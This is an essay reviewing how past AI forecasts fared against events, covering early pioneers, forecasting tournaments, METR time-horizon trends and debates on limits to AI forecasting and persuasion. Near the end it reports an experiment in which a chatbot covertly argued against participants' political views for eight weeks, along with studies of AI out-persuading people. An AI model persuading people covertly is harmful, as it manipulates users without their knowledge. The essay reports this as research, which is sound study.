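Proofs that don't come from language models can be unreadable too. Nobody will ever read the 200-terabyte proof about coloured numbers, and the human proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, fills thousands of journal pages that very few people have read in full. AI proofs can also be readable. The October paper on the zeta function has 199 pages, and the one on equations with solutions in fractions has 62. Alpöge expects others to simplify his proof massively, perhaps very soon.

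AI may do much of that work as well. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had been working on the same hypothesis without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. Finding a mistake in a long argument is easier than explaining why a correct one works, but it still requires following the argument. A sceptic who thinks machines can prove theorems but can't explain them could predict that, by a stated date, no AI will have turned Alpöge's code into a paper from which number theorists can learn the main ideas.

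## The record of dated forecasts, too early and too late

The dates set in AI forecasts began to pass in the 1960s, and for decades the best-known forecasts overestimated progress. Since 2022, people who answered forecasting questions about AI have mostly underestimated what the systems could do, while their forecasts of AI's effects on the world have overestimated some effects and underestimated others.

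### Simon and Good

In a 1957 talk, published the next year with Allen Newell, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after the talk. The theorem took almost as long, if a computer's 1996 proof about the axioms of logic counts as important. Nobody can say exactly when the music forecast came true, because Simon and Newell didn't specify which critics had to admire the music.

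The optimists had reasons for their forecasts. The first AI researchers thought the principles behind great chess would turn out to underlie all intelligent behaviour, according to a history of the field quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), who worked for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder, to track down the original sources of many early forecasts. Some researchers also expected to learn within a few years how people think.

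In a 1960 essay, which he reprinted in a 1965 book, Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". The forecast was wrong. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level intelligence, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving machinery. But people can have a comparative advantage without being better at anything. Suppose a machine is a hundred times as productive as a person at accounting and twice as productive at digging. If there aren't enough machines for both jobs, it makes sense to use them for accounting and leave the digging to people. Simon may therefore have meant that machines would be able to do every human job, as he is usually understood. The passage shows that he distinguished what machines could do from what employers would use them for.

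The mathematician I. J. Good made his forecasts more carefully. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 13 and 30 years. This guess assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought likely. In 1962 he guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. In eight years, his estimate of the wait had grown from 16 years to 24. Good was still too early, but he gave error bars and revised his date, as a forecaster should.

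### Radiologists and drivers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who had popularised backpropagation, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks his forecast as missed.

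Hinton was partly right about reading images. A Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, whose first results appeared in 2023, compared AI-supported breast screening with the usual method, in which two radiologists read each scan. Screening with AI support found at least as many cancers and cut the radiologists' reading by 44 percent. But a typical AI program looks for a few conditions on one kind of scan, while radiologists read all kinds, decide which scans a patient needs and discuss the results with other doctors.

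Hinton was wrong about radiologists' jobs. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55 percent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even if a program could do the whole job, a hospital might keep its radiologists for reasons other than the program's limits, such as a law requiring a doctor to sign each report, or doctors ordering more scans because reading them has become cheaper.

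In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020. Tesla didn't start a robotaxi service until June 2025, in part of Austin, Texas, with an employee in each car. But another company, Waymo, had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by spring 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities.

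Computers could drive by 2020, so anyone who took Musk's missed deadlines as evidence that they couldn't was wrong. People still do almost all the world's driving, partly because a car that can drive in a carefully mapped city can't necessarily drive everywhere. Companies also need permits and have to build fleets, and most people keep a car for years before replacing it. A forecast of a million robotaxis can fail for any of these reasons, so its failure alone is weak evidence of how well the cars drive.

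### Betting against AI

Some people who expected slow progress have bet on it. In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered a bet to anyone who thought AGI was close, based on milestones that included high benchmark scores, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could do the dishes. Barnett conceded in March 2023, long before the bet was due, because he thought he would very probably lose. Besiroglu later took the side of fast progress in a bet with Litt.

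The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on one of his exams in January 2023. He then bet that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. About ten weeks later, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam. One exam couldn't settle the bet, but most of the improvement for which Caplan had allowed six years had already happened.

These stories involve only a few people, and a bet that somebody concedes early gets more attention than one still running. A better test is to ask many people the same questions in advance and keep every answer.

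### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were a mix of experts in fields such as AI and climate change and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of forecasting, mostly about world events. Organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025.

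Four of those concerned AI's results on tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
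|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups thought all four outcomes unlikely, and the superforecasters were further off each time. If the outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But rapid progress in language models caused all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

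Across all the questions, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters. On climate technology, both groups expected too much, and the experts were further off. The experts expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect more of it, which made the experts' forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for carbon capture.

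Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. That was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

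The forecasters who were most accurate on the 38 questions disagreed about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A good forecast of next year's benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that someone is right about what machines will eventually do.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

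Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people had forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had no more than a few years' experience in AI. Half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030, so as a group they expected much faster progress than the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
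| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple jobs on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

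The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but those for Cybench were 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI thinks that some forecasters didn't extrapolate from earlier scores and that others expected companies to hide strong hacking results.

Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. This may be partly because some of the benchmark's problems are flawed, as OpenAI later found, which limits how high a model can fairly score. Epoch AI doubted this explanation, but it assumed a lower rate of flawed problems than OpenAI's audit found.

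Revenue was the biggest surprise. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the three companies were probably earning revenue at an annual rate of about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Even from the corrected figure, revenue grew nearly fivefold, while many forecasters expected it to double or triple in a year. But they expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did. Forecasters could extrapolate from previous scores for the benchmarks, but had much less data on AI's effects on the world.

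People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. This is possible because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that machines with high scores are a long way from doing people's jobs.

Forecasts that underestimated AI progress missed by more in 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own and other people's forecasts with events. In August 2025 he had predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people predicted. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that mostly only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic. He estimates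 that what those leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, was also too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's creators, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the pace they had described, and by July 2026 they had raised this to about 75 percent. At that pace, a change that the scenario puts twelve months away takes sixteen. But Todd notes that the scenario underestimated revenue. In the scenario, the largest AI company is earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

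### Armstrong and Sotala on experts

The forecasts that matter most for claims about AI's limits are about human-level AI, and most of those aren't due yet. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) therefore looked for signs of forecasting skill that can be checked before the outcome is known. Two researchers had searched the literature for them and found 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 predictions to a single year, using the middle of a range or the year given a 50 percent chance. He then labelled each predictor as an expert, such as an AI researcher or software developer, or as a non-expert, such as a journalist.

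The experts' predictions often differed by fifty years or more, so most of them had to be wrong by a wide margin. They also resembled the predictions of non-experts. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The pattern was much the same among 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise helped.

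Experts may still have been more accurate, since two groups can choose similar delays while one of them chooses better, as Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge. But they had reasons to expect experts to do badly. People develop good judgement when they make similar decisions many times and soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster gets this feedback every day, but nobody has ever been able to compare a forecast of human-level AI with its actual arrival.

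A popular joke says that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. In the 55 cases where the predictor's remaining lifespan could be estimated, only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death, so the joke seems unfair. A date about 20 years away is also attractive because it makes the work sound important but is unlikely to embarrass anybody soon. A third of the experts chose dates in that range, but this is only weak evidence that they chose them for this reason.

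A field's leading experts aren't always the best guides to it. In a follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) compared the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop with Dreyfus's criticism. Dreyfus was right about the programs of the 1960s, while the workshop's organisers were much too optimistic. By any reasonable standard of the time, the organisers should have been more reliable, because they knew the subject and he was an outsider.

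### Two questions, 69 years apart

A large survey can average out individual mistakes but not the effects of wording. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, respondents as a group gave even odds of machines matching humans by 2047 when the question was about every task, and by 2116 when it was about every occupation.

The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it wasn't a fluke of one survey. Grace and colleagues point out two differences between the questions that may partly explain it. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This probably made them concentrate on the hardest cases. Respondents who were asked about tasks got no such list, and only they were told to assume that science would continue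 without major disruption.

The 69-year gap between the combined forecasts for tasks and occupations can come from a much less dramatic difference in opinion, because the forecast for occupations rises so slowly. Its probability goes from 10 percent in 2037 to 50 percent in 2116, an average of about half a percentage point a year. If people become 5 points more doubtful, the 50 percent date moves by about ten years. For tasks, the probability rises by about 2 points a year, so the same change moves the date by less than three years.

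Grace and colleagues also estimated the timeline indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it, and extrapolating from the answers. The median result was 19 years. Estimates from the same survey therefore placed human-level AI 19, 24 or 93 years away, depending on the question, so none of these numbers should be treated as *the* expert forecast.

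The researchers were also wrong about the order of events. They expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous mathematical problem. AI has now done the mathematics, but it is still unclear whether it can write a best-selling novel. According to Todd, a later survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, from December 2024, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, which was 28 years too late.

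Averages also hide how much experts disagree. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast whether AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

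In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave new dates for AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale that beats 90 percent of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

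A headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 would leave out the condition that AGI arrives at all. An 80 percent chance that it ever arrives, times a 50 percent chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does, gives 40 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s, and that date is approximate because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly. Oddly, it is also later than 2047, the date in the 2023 survey. Machines should meet the panel's definition sooner, because it leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost more than a person. The two dates don't show that experts have become more pessimistic, because different people answered, and they answered a question about what a panel would agree on.

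### Why the misses can't simply be counted

Counting who has been wrong more often doesn't settle the argument, because a prediction that machines will never have a skill can't be proved wrong until they acquire it. Suppose that once every ten years, starting in year 0, one person predicts that machines will have some skill within a decade and another predicts that they never will. Suppose also that machines acquire the skill in year 55. By year 50, five of the optimists' forecasts have failed and none of the pessimists' have. Five years later, the sixth optimist is proved right and all six pessimists are proved wrong.

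Fifty years of missed deadlines would look the same whether a skill was impossible for machines or only took longer than expected. A dated forecast can fail when its date passes, but a forecast of "never" can fail only when a machine succeeds, so until then it can't appear in a list of failed forecasts. Chess followed this pattern. Simon and Newell forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and from 1967, when the ten years ran out, until 1997, their forecast was a well-known embarrassment. During that time, anyone who had said that no computer would ever be champion seemed wise. When a computer beat the world champion in 1997, it showed that Simon and Newell had been wrong about the date by 30 years and that the people who said "never" had been wrong about what was possible.

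Armstrong and Sotala's database has the same gap. They wanted to study dates, so they reasonably analysed only the 95 predictions that gave one for human-level AI. Claims that AI is impossible belong among the other 162. Someone who cites the database's 15 failed forecasts as a victory for the sceptics is using a test that the sceptics' strongest claims couldn't fail, because those claims gave no date.

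Famous errors are also a selected sample. AI Forecast Ledger records what it calls the "loudest" predictions about AI. Of the five it had graded by September 2026, only the forecast of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four misses included Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Yet the tournament's participants, who answered questions about some of the same years, underestimated AI progress, including the chance of that gold medal. Both records can be accurate, because a bold forecast by a famous person gets attention, while few people quote the hundreds of forecasters who gave the same event a 5 percent chance.

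Selection also distorts the history of AI. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. People still cite this as an example of the field's early hype, but Minsky said the journalist had made it up, and Muehlhauser found many other errors in the article. Even near the peak of the early optimism, most researchers in one survey were more cautious than the famous forecasts suggest. Muehlhauser describes this 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, in which only 27 percent expected adult human-level AI within 20 years and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50.

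Muehlhauser has a similar worry about collections of forecasts. He examined 65 forecasts from a collection that began with the search behind Armstrong and Sotala's database. About 70 percent of them came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews. Most early AI papers didn't discuss when human-level AI would arrive, and researchers who thought it was far off may have had less reason to write about it. A different search might have produced a different pattern.

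Selection also skews the record of pessimistic forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who supposedly said that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which held ten people. People repeat such remarks because they turned out to be ridiculous, but rarely quote engineers who correctly said that a perpetual motion machine would never work. A list of failed predictions that something would never happen therefore doesn't show that such predictions are usually wrong.

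We can score people who say "never" if they also answer questions with dates. Someone who is 99 percent sure that no machine will ever do something can't consistently give it more than a 1 percent chance of happening by 2030 or any other year. Anyone who held that view in 2022 about a machine winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad would have done even worse on that question than the superforecasters, who gave it 2.3 percent. Someone who made many such claims about different skills would still score well overall if machines acquired very few of those skills by the stated dates. But a good score wouldn't show that the remaining skills were impossible for machines, because someone who expected machines to acquire them in 2060 could have given the same low probabilities and earned the same score.

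## How far ahead a limit on AI can be justified

Someone who replaces "never" with a low probability for each of the next few years needs evidence about those years, as does someone who predicts that machines will soon have a skill. Both usually start with how fast AI has been improving. A steady trend is good evidence about next year but poor evidence about five years from now, because small errors in the growth rate compound and trends can change with little warning. A claim about five years from now also needs a reason why progress will stop or continue.

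### How METR measures time horizons

The trend that people quote most comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes with a stated success rate, usually half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then gets six attempts at each task, which a program scores, and METR fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as:

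> ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time *t*. A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is one half, the left side is 0, so the 50 percent horizon is the time at which log₂ *t* equals α/β. When *p* is 80 percent, the left side is ln 4. If β is 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, so a model with a 50 percent chance of completing ten-hour tasks would have an 80 percent chance on two-hour tasks.

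The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes people, and models usually finish several times faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours, because METR's tasks are mostly about software and come with full instructions and a clear test of success. The people who set the times are also new to each project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time on average, but success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

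### The results of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. That increase is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, which is slower than the reported rate. At 3.6 months per doubling, one hour would have become about 47 hours.

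The two rates can differ because a rate calculated from two models depends only on those two, while a fitted trend also uses the models in between. METR also changed the tasks. When it enlarged its earlier set, it warned in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the trend was "somewhat sensitive to task composition". METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026 it considered any measurement above 16 hours on its tasks unreliable.

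Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans affects the horizons more than it affects their growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If every horizon were 2.3 times too long, the true figures would be 26 minutes and just under 12 hours, and the second would still be 27 times the first. An error that affected only the long tasks would change the growth rate. For example, METR may have used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

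Increasing an AI's time horizon by the same factor doesn't always take the same amount of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Above 30 minutes, where recent models are, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take.

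### Why a trend gives little warning of a ceiling

Suppose that one quantity grows exponentially from 1. Others also start at 1 and grow at almost the same rate early on, but they follow S-curves that level off at a ceiling *C*. When the exponential reaches *x*, an S-curve has reached *C* / (1 + (*C* − 1)/*x*), which gives these values:

| Exponential | S-curve with ceiling 100 | S-curve with ceiling 1,000 |
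|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 34 | 48 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 |

When the exponential reaches 10, the curve that will level off at 100 is only 8 percent lower. If that curve's doubling time was 3.6 months at the start, it is now about 4 months. Nobody could be confident of detecting this change, because it is smaller than the difference between METR's reported rate and the rate calculated from two models.

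Estimating the ceiling from early measurements is no easier. Suppose somebody knows the early growth rate exactly and takes one measurement when exponential growth would have reached 10. A reading of 9.0 implies a ceiling of 81, a reading of 9.5 implies 171, and a reading of 9.9 implies 891. Real measurements of time horizons are far less precise. METR chose not to fit an S-curve to its data for the same reason, since small differences in the early part of the curve can produce wildly different ceilings. It had also seen no sign of slowing, but the table shows that growth would have barely slowed if the ceiling were ten times the present level.

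Progress can also speed up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI capability began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, so forecasts that extended the earlier trend would have been too low.

Even if the growth rate stays constant, uncertainty about what it is quickly makes longer forecasts useless. The next table starts from 27 hours and uses three doubling times: the 3.6 months that METR reported in November, the 4.2 months implied by the two models above, and the 7 months that METR originally found for 2019 to 2025. A working week is 40 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours.

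| Doubling time | Horizon after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 7 working weeks | 1.4 working years | 1,400 working years |
| 4.2 months | 5 working weeks | 0.7 working years | 270 working years |
| 7 months | 2 working weeks | 7 working weeks | 5 working years |

The fastest rate gives a task length about three times that of the slowest after one year, and about 270 times after five years. It is also unclear what a task of 1,400 working years would be, or how METR would time people on one.

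### Forecasts of the time horizon

Trend forecasts for a single year can be quite good. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made on 14 January, when the longest 50 percent horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up, she chose 24 hours as her median, with a 20 percent chance of less than 15 and a 20 percent chance of more than 40. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too low. But the estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model might have been barely better than the previous one or already above her whole range. METR's figure of 27 hours in November was close to her original median, although METR measured it on different tasks.

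Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast the longest 80 percent horizon at the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from the superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, this result had passed the public's year-end forecast and was within half an hour of the other two.

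The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original rate, so they may have expected the older trend to return. Their longer forecast assumed a much sharper slowdown. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon at 80 percent success by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Eight hours is 1.2 doublings above 3.4 hours, so the experts allowed three or four years for a step that would take less than nine months at seven months per doubling. The trend gave them no reason to expect this slowdown, though they may have had other good reasons.

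LEAP's experts had been too cautious before. In late 2025, their median forecast for AI's score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The jump looks smaller in light of a reader's comment on the page, which says that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them.

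### Tasks without an automatic check

A trend measured on one kind of task supports forecasts only about similar tasks. METR's time horizons come from tasks that a program can score, which are also the easiest for developers to train models on. Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up since 2024 may not extend to work that is harder to check.

METR's November tests included some of that work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, so these results support the claim that models can't do this work yet, but not that they never will. In its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026)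 also saw a substantial step up on checkable tasks but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI does far better on tests than in real work, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. For 1 September, an extrapolation from benchmark scores put the best 80 percent horizon at 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that the real horizons were about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own research work and 9 minutes for Google's, so the extrapolation was too high by factors of 133 and 177. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations implied.

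Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's November measurement was up to 27 hours at 50 percent success, and the horizon at 80 percent success must be shorter. If it were a fifth as long, as in the example above, it would be about 5.4 hours, still 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Part of the gap may also arise because employees give AI tasks that nobody could do as described, an objection Naam discusses. But METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will do a researcher's job should therefore give the workplace figures a lot of weight, even though they cover only a few months.

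A sceptic can argue that models will lag at judgement because nobody can give them quick and accurate feedback on it. How long that holds depends on whether developers find another source of feedback, such as expert graders or models that grade each other well.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, also gives a reason to expect a slowdown on the checkable tasks themselves. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' computing budgets. A company that uses 2 percent of its computing power for this training can use ten times as much without buying more computers, but one that already uses half can at most double that share before it needs more. The post estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. METR reported the same rate in November, so the slowdown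 had not yet appeared, but the forecast period runs to the end of 2027.

### Limits that bind people too

Some limits are permanent but apply to people and machines alike. In a chaotic system such as the weather, where small errors might double every two days, measuring the starting conditions ten times as accurately extends a useful forecast by less than a week. No amount of intelligence removes this limit, but whether machines can surpass people depends on how close people already are to it. In noughts and crosses, a careful adult plays perfectly, so a machine can't do better. Perfect play is also the limit in chess, but grandmasters turned out to be far below it.

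For forecasts, the arithmetic is simple. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. If an event has probability *p* given everything the forecaster could know, and she says *f*, her expected score is:

> *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

No amount of skill can remove the first term, which is 0.21 for an event with a 70 percent chance. A forecaster who says 60 percent adds 0.01 to that, so even a perfect forecaster would score only slightly better.

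But the floor depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a machine reads local news in forty languages and can tell that half of these "70 percent" events have a 95 percent chance and the other half 45 percent. Its floor is then about 0.15. Missing information limits both people and machines, but they may lack different information.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to far surpass people, as it has in chess, at relatively few real-world mental tasks. At many others, they think chance makes some error unavoidable and people already perform close to the limit. They predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at two such tasks, "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" and "persuading people to act against their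 own self-interest". The comparison is particularly with teams of people, who may use simple automated tools.

The prediction is bolder than most because it identifies a specific obstacle and specifies which people the machines have to beat. But it has no date, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they didn't try to give probabilities. They also admit they haven't settled how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration or running out of patience. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be, but the evidence is more mixed.

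The most direct test of forecasting is ForecastBench, which asks people and models about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, reported that superforecasters were still ahead, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). If models kept improving at the same rate, they would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. A tie would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny only that AI will be meaningfully better than people at forecasting. Many of the questions also concern things like share prices and temperatures rather than geopolitics.

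Hurricanes are a useful comparison because the atmosphere is chaotic and the official forecasters are trained people with excellent tools. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that up to 6 September that season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30 percent at five days ahead. This shows that experts can work on a chaotic system for decades and still predict it much less accurately than is possible. Elections may be different, since there are fewer of them to learn from and people react to forecasts.

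The persuasion results count more against Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning than against their prediction. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. If people had been close to the limit of persuasion, AI could not have beaten professionals by that much. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interest. They had already objected to an earlier test, in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. The same objection applies to the new study if its donors were glad to have given.

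Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 participants in which a chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. This is reassuring about covert persuasion, at least by this method. The experiment doesn't test the prediction, because it measured opinions rather than actions that require sacrifice, and it compared two ways of using AI rather than comparing AI with trained people.

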